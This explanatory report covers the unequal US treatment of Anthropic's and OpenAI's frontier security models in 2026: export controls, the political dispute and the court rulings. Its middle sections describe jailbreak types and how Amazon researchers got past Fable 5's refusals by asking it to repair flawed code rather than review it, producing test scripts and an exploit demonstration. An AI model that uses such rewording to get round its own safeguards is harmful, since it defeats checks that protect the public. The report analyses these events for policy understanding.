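# Unequal government treatment of frontier AI models with similar dangerous capabilities

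## Release controls on AI models and the events of 2026

A release control is any government order, licence requirement or request that limits who may use an AI model, or when. The United States began to impose such controls on leading commercial models in 2026, and it did not treat the companies alike. On 22 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for computer security work, and listed new partnerships with governments in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. By then its rival Anthropic had been under a US Commerce Department export control for ten days and had switched off its strongest security model, Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Yet the two models had scored about the same on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI model can reproduce known software flaws, with 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios compared the scores in *White House quiet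 on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* and asked the White House and OpenAI for comment, but neither replied.

OpenAI wrote in *Daybreak* (2026), its announcement of the update, that only verified security professionals would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, under monitoring and extra checks, and that it had discussed the release with the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had worked with the company on testing before release. Both firms limited their security models to selected users. OpenAI selected its users itself, whereas Anthropic had received a legally binding letter that barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5.

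### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training sets its weights, the numerical parameters that, together with the model's architecture, make up the whole working system. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and host the models on servers that answer customers' prompts, so they can cut off any customer at any time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run the model, and no later order can withdraw it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, names the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as publishers of open-weight models that come close to the American frontier. The American controls of 2026 applied to hosted models.

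Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Training makes the model inclined to refuse them. Most filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block the answer when they detect, for example, a request for attack code. Monitoring detects patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In June, Anthropic began keeping customer traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to help detect such patterns.

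A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, often just an oddly worded prompt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. The company's classifiers refuse some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so the user can use the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model jailbreak-proof. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before previewing its next model, GPT-5.6, and still planned for testers to find new ones.

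Strong safeguards also hinder people with good reasons to ask dangerous questions. Developers offer them vetted access, which means releasing a model only to chosen organisations, such as companies that defend critical software. Anthropic's programme is called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber.

### Why hacking and biology

Most software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break in. Code that takes advantage of such a flaw is called an exploit. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the software's developers do not yet know about. Until recently, only a few specialists could find them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating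 system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched these flaws, but an attacker with the same model could have found them first. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year but concedes that nobody can estimate it well.

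This ability is hard to control because defenders need it too. A request to look for flaws in a program reads the same whether the sender means to repair it or attack it.

Biology raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into the body. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Although Anthropic had not trained them for the task, they beat specialised systems built for work on proteins. This skill could benefit gene therapy, but the company warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-5.5, its main model of the spring, "High" for both cyber and biological capability on its internal risk scale, one step short of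 "Critical" for cyber.

All these reports come from companies that sell the models, but American officials acted as if they believed them. By late April the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government networks, was using Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Concern about hacking has driven most American measures since then, though Quartz (2026) lists biology among the abilities that drew officials' attention to GPT-5.6.

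### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They are the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

Fable 5 was intended for general use. When one of its classifiers detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training a rival model on its answers), the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and accepted that some of the diverted requests would be harmless. In all other sessions, Fable 5 performs practically the same as Mythos 5.

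Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5. At launch, only organisations that already had Mythos Preview, chiefly members of Project Glasswing, could use it. Anthropic also planned a separate scheme for selected biologists, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and the company protects Mythos 5 mainly by choosing its users carefully. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would therefore effectively have access to Mythos 5 until the company noticed. As a result, a report of a hole in Fable 5's safeguards could concern both products, as one did in June.

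OpenAI divides access to its models in a similar way, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out on the day of the launch. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get it with fewer restrictions, and a smaller group with more demanding work gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, for which OpenAI requires stronger account security. GPT-5.5-Cyber is therefore the nearest counterpart to Mythos 5, and ordinary GPT-5.5 is the nearest to Fable 5. The match is loose because OpenAI describes the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as more capable than GPT-5.5 as well as more permissive, whereas Anthropic's two models differ only in their safeguards.

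### Forms of control, from a request to a ban

The weakest release control is a request, which has no legal force. A company can refuse, though doing so would somewhat strain its relations with officials. In April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, and in June the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

A customer list goes further, since officials approve which organisations get the model. OpenAI shared the names of its GPT-5.6 preview partners with the government, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers the administration had approved could use the flagship version. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached his own list to a letter about Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights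 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Under pre-release review, government testers examine a model before customers get it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access. A compulsory review can stop a launch, but a voluntary one may constrain a company less than a customer list does. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned Congress that the voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

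A licence requirement has the force of law. In June, the Commerce Department imposed one through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains both terms and doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release. Lawyers at Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that they knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds that covered every foreign person.

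The strongest form of release control is a ban, under which nobody may use the model. By its terms, the June letter imposed only a licence requirement, and American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched the models off for everyone, which had the same effect as a ban.

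### Timeline

- 7 April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to make the model generally available.

- 23 and 24 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users and, a day later, to developers who build products on its models.

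- 29 April. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to press reports. Officials feared misuse, and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use.

- 2 June. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary review of the most capable models. On the same day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as several weeks of work with partners that included the US government.

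- 9 June. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted users.

- 12 June. The Commerce Department, after Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak of Fable 5, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, Anthropic's own staff included. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, Washington time, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026); the company took both models offline.

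- 22 June. OpenAI released its update to GPT-5.5-Cyber for verified defenders.

- 26 June. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the government's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could return to a government-approved set of American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off.

- 30 June. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

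- 9 July. OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6 to the public, with the administration's approval.

- 3 and 4 August. The White House announced that it had finished the review framework on time and would not publish it, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Leading AI companies met officials the next day and agreed to take part.

- 9 September. A coalition of policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter that ARI (2026), the Washington nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, posted.

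- 29 September. Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on the companies' internal safety controls, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both attended the White House meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

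- December 2026. The framework and the Accord remain voluntary, and Congress has passed no law on the release of frontier models. Anthropic now vets security professionals itself, through a programme with three levels of access that it opened in October and that includes a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

The two companies' restrictions in June and July differed more in how they came about than in how long they lasted. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was limited to its preview group for 13. Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using because of an order it had to obey the same evening. OpenAI had shown officials its model before launch, agreed to a delay and said publicly that such a process should not become the norm. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model closest to Mythos 5 in purpose, faced no publicly known government limit.

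The end of the export controls did not restore all previous access. When the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, at home and abroad. On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 reached the public, Quartz described Mythos 5 as still confined to a narrow set of American organisations. For four days in late June, some users had regained access to the version with weaker safeguards while no customer could use the version with stronger ones.

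### Four explanations

The unequal treatment has four competing explanations. The security explanation is that Anthropic's models, or the holes in their safeguards, posed a greater danger than OpenAI's when officials acted. The political explanation is that the administration's quarrels with Anthropic and better relations with OpenAI determined which company received an order rather than a request. The disclosure explanation is that Anthropic brought the controls on itself by telling the public and the government how dangerous its models were. The fourth explanation is that officials had no settled rule for when to intervene and only partial legal authority, so they dealt with each model as it came to their attention, using whatever powers were available.

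## The government's case that Anthropic's models posed the greater risk

The security explanation depends on what officials knew on 12 June. By their account, they had a report that testers had bypassed the safeguards of one product, Fable 5, which restricted access to the most capable hacking model then known. They say they asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic declined. The case assumes that officials had no such report about OpenAI and that OpenAI had not refused a similar request. If so, the two companies were in different positions even if their models were equally capable. According to Digital Today, an official told The Information that the order stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to fix its models and that the White House had no plan to extend it to other companies.

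### 11 and 12 June

By Thursday 11 June, two days after Fable 5's public release, researchers testing the model at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way round its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. Their sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could endanger the financial system. Jassy told him about the bypass the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, including other companies' models.

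Other accounts differ. Cai and Haslett's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Politico's account of the two days, cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had discussed only broader concerns about AI, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once and Future Fable 3*.

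That night Amazon gave officials its report on the bypass. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, but it does not name the companies or describe what they had found. On Friday, Anthropic believed that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called top White House officials to a meeting on Friday morning. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, took part, and Bessent joined remotely. One official told Politico that officials also checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they now had "proof".

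They then tried to reach Dario Amodei. A person close to Anthropic said that the request came around noon, that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat".

Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials urged him to withdraw the model and work with them on the fault. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Lutnick's letter followed at 5:21 p.m. and warned of civil and criminal penalties.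 Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree most about whether Anthropic had a choice. A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that officials had just declared a deadline. The timing partly supports both accounts. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived, so officials kept talking after it passed. But those talks began with an ultimatum, which is hard to reconcile with begging. The Decoder reports instead that the 90 minutes started with the letter and were only the time allowed for compliance.

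Anthropic also complained that it had received no details of the threat. It probably knew which finding was at issue, since Amazon had reported the bypass to it and Amodei spent the calls arguing about how serious the bypass was. But it may not have known why the government considered the bypass so dangerous.

The two sides also disagree about the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had heard about the plan several times and had not objected. Administration officials said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. But the order's voluntary review did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic could not have completed it without delaying the launch.

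### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and is a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, has publicly described Amazon's report in detail. Anthropic had asked for her opinion of it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. She argues that nobody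 could meaningfully fix the behaviour, that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, and that every other capable model behaves the same way.

The finding still had some bearing on attacks. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to spot flaws. Anthropic itself later reported that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit the flaw, which sounds worse than patch testing.

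Anthropic answered on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had reached only into the safety margin. On the day of the order, the company had said that other public models found these flaws without any bypass, which would make GPT-5.5 more permissive than Fable 5 by that measure.

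About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe, made a similar point in an open letter that Kahn describes. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other recent models and Chinese models could all review code in the way Amazon had reported. Moussouris's colleagues had signed the letter without reading Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about the report, though still good evidence about what rival models can do.

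Mowshowitz thinks the government's concern was baseless, but also gives the best reply to Anthropic's comparison. Fable 5 was supposed to refuse this kind of work, a simple rewording got past the refusal, and nobody could be sure that the next user would ask only for something GPT-5.5 could also do. Mowshowitz likens this to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, which should make the keeper worry about the cage. The design of Amazon's test gives this reply some weight, because the researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models can often find too. Anthropic's comparison therefore could not show what the same wording might get Fable 5 to do on a harder target.

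Mowshowitz proposes an experiment to settle whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some would attack the software with Fable 5 and the bypass, and others with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 users did no better, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it does not settle the question.

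Two government bodies seem to have reached different conclusions. The NSA's check convinced White House officials. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Mowshowitz's *Fable 6* records that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, concluded from this that the whole intervention had been unnecessary. That goes too far, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic. But the NSA was not neutral either. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

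Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, at least for this technique, but right that a fix would hinder defenders.

After the repair, blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic compared them. A user who repeats Amazon's test may therefore get much the same help from the older model. The repair makes sense only if officials feared what else might get through the opening, not the particular results in Amazon's report.

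### The bar set by Mythos

Officials had a reason to worry more about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards than about one in GPT-5.5's. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration to make sure the government's own security systems were strong enough.

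If the official's claim is true, it would justify different treatment, because the same jailbreak does more damage in a more capable model. Anthropic's own statements support this claim. Even in the post announcing Fable 5's return, the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model.

The argument has two weaknesses. Officials described the bar only by naming a model, without giving a test or a score, so outsiders cannot check which models were below it on 12 June. Such a bar also applies to every company, so it justifies different treatment only while rivals are below it, and ten days later GPT-5.5-Cyber had a slightly higher CyberGym score than Mythos 5. On 26 June the administration did ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, as a general bar would require, but it had given Anthropic an order.

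The bar also provides little information about Fable 5 with its safeguards intact. The argument therefore depends on how much the bypass unlocked, which Anthropic disputes based on its tests.

Officials gave inconsistent accounts of what would end the controls. On 12 June one official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The next day David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president and former White House AI chief, wrote that the administration hoped to lift the control as soon as Anthropic had fixed the fault. A better filter on Fable 5 would meet Sacks's condition without making any government system safer. Sacks's account fits better with how the controls ended. They ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained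 the filter, and Lutnick credited two weeks of work with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks gave the fullest account of the government's complaint about Anthropic's conduct. In the post, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and Amodei declined. Sacks thought this was inconsistent for a company that puts safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He denied that the order had anything to do with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

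Other officials said much the same. Some had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not take down a model with a known fault. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing.

A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Sacks's account is partly second-hand. He presented it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, and Politico does not list him among those on the calls. Politico's version, in which Amodei asked for more time and information and did not agree to a withdrawal, can explain both accounts. Officials who wanted the model down that afternoon would have heard a refusal, while Anthropic could say that it was still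 willing to work on the problem. Nothing suggests that Anthropic could have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so the demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

Mowshowitz scorns the order but thinks Anthropic should have agreed to one. He thinks companies should make a habit of taking a model down when the government asks and arguing afterwards, because a later request may be better justified.

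A refusal would be a fair reason to treat two companies differently if both had received a request over the same fault. Regulators in many fields ask first and compel only those who decline, and on this view OpenAI avoided an order in late June by agreeing to a request. But Anthropic said publicly on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had reported, and the officials whom Politico and Axios quoted described no demand that OpenAI fix or withdraw that model, so OpenAI had no opportunity to refuse one.

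### The list of Mythos users

Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. Some weeks earlier, the company had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that would receive Mythos Preview, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic later told officials about roughly 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says those 50 already had access when officials learned of them. Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic had added them without consulting officials, according to the summary in Shortform's *All In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks, Friedberg* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that it had worked with the government on the expansion, which may have been true of the 111 organisations but not of the later additions.

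One of the additional organisations was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (WIRED, 2026) identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator and an investor in Anthropic. The White House alleged direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. SK Telecom denied any ties to China. WIRED found that the company did not appear to have large operations in China, although other firms in its parent group have extensive interests there.

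Both sides agree that the White House objected and that Anthropic cut off the company's access. The White House says officials threatened export controls at that point, while people close to the company say Anthropic complied without any threat. An earlier lapse may have added to the distrust. Tom's Hardware reports that in April unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach to gain access to Mythos Preview.

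This reason has less to do with model scores than any of the government's others. Vetted access protects the public only if the developer chooses its users well, and when a developer adds dozens of names to an agreed list, officials have reason to insist on approving users themselves. OpenAI also chose its own users for GPT-5.5-Cyber, but no similar dispute over its list has become public. If Anthropic did add the 50 names without consultation, officials had a reason to supervise it more closely than OpenAI.

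But the list is a poor reason for what the letter did. SK Telecom had lost its access days before, and the letter mentioned neither the company nor China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak with the company. A government-approved customer list, like the one Lutnick later imposed, would have dealt with the problem. Anyone could use Fable 5, so it had no customer list to supervise.

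### Release to the public

A way to bypass a model's safeguards is more dangerous when the model is widely available. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, any of whom could have tried the bypass once they heard of it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified professionals and monitored their use, so far fewer people could have exploited a similar flaw, and OpenAI would have known who they were. This is a sound reason to treat Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.5-Cyber, even if the underlying models were equally capable.

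Public availability does not explain why the government treated Fable 5 differently from ordinary GPT-5.5, which had been public since April. Nor does it explain the control on Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations had. Mowshowitz argues there was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them even if the bypass of Fable 5 was real. Officials could answer that they no longer trusted Anthropic's choice of users. Still, public availability seems to have mattered to them, since they let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5.

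Jassy's warning about all frontier models weakens the claim that officials simply followed the evidence, because they acted on the part of his message that came with a report about one product. If Amazon tested Fable 5 because the administration asked for feedback on it, the lack of a similar report about GPT-5.5 may mean only that nobody asked for one. Anthropic's comparison suggests that the same test would have found the same flaws in OpenAI's model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a broader reason for the block, describing it as part of an effort to create standards for evaluating the most powerful new models, according to MLex.

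## The case that political relationships decided who was restricted

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users on 12 June, the company had been in open conflict with the Trump administration for fifteen weeks. OpenAI had no such conflict and had accepted military contract terms that Anthropic refused. The political explanation is that these relationships, more than any difference between the models, determined which company received an order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, cites "bad blood with Anthropic" and the administration's record of targeting its opponents, and sees little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

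Relationships could have affected the decision if officials retaliated against a critic, favoured an ally, or listened to companies with something to gain. Most of the public evidence concerns retaliation, because Anthropic sued the government twice over how the Pentagon had treated it.

### The contract terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe a good working relationship. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance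 of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered both subjects. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

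The private emails stayed polite, but both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even by democracies. Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that wording. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

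### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", announced the supply chain designation, and said that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon would use the next six months to switch to "a better and more patriotic service".

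OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Canadian Lawyer cites. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping to its limits.

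Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation, in which he described Anthropic as hostile.

Other departments obeyed the president's instruction. Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and offices of the Commerce Department removed them in early March. In June Bessent led the talks with Anthropic and Commerce issued the order, so the officials who restricted its models had already taken part in the boycott. This is weaker evidence that political relationships decided the restrictions than it looks, because the officials had joined the boycott on an instruction to the whole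 government.

### What the courts have ruled

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as calling the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

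Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, sets out the legal test for retaliation. A company must show three things: that it engaged in constitutionally protected activity, such as speech on a public issue; that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity; and that the activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response. If the company succeeds, the government must prove that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

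The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms privately. The district court rejected this for several reasons. The usage limits had been in place for two years without causing distrust. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the sanctions came the day after Amodei's statement. Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract, which implied that accepting the terms would not have prevented the sanctions. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" and concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic".

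The D.C. Circuit in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

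Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority agreed Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The judges wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it had no hidden access to models already in use. The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using old ones forever.

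Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

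The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The law in Lin's case applies only if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition. Lin also reviewed Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. But the courts drew different conclusions about motive from Michael's memorandum.

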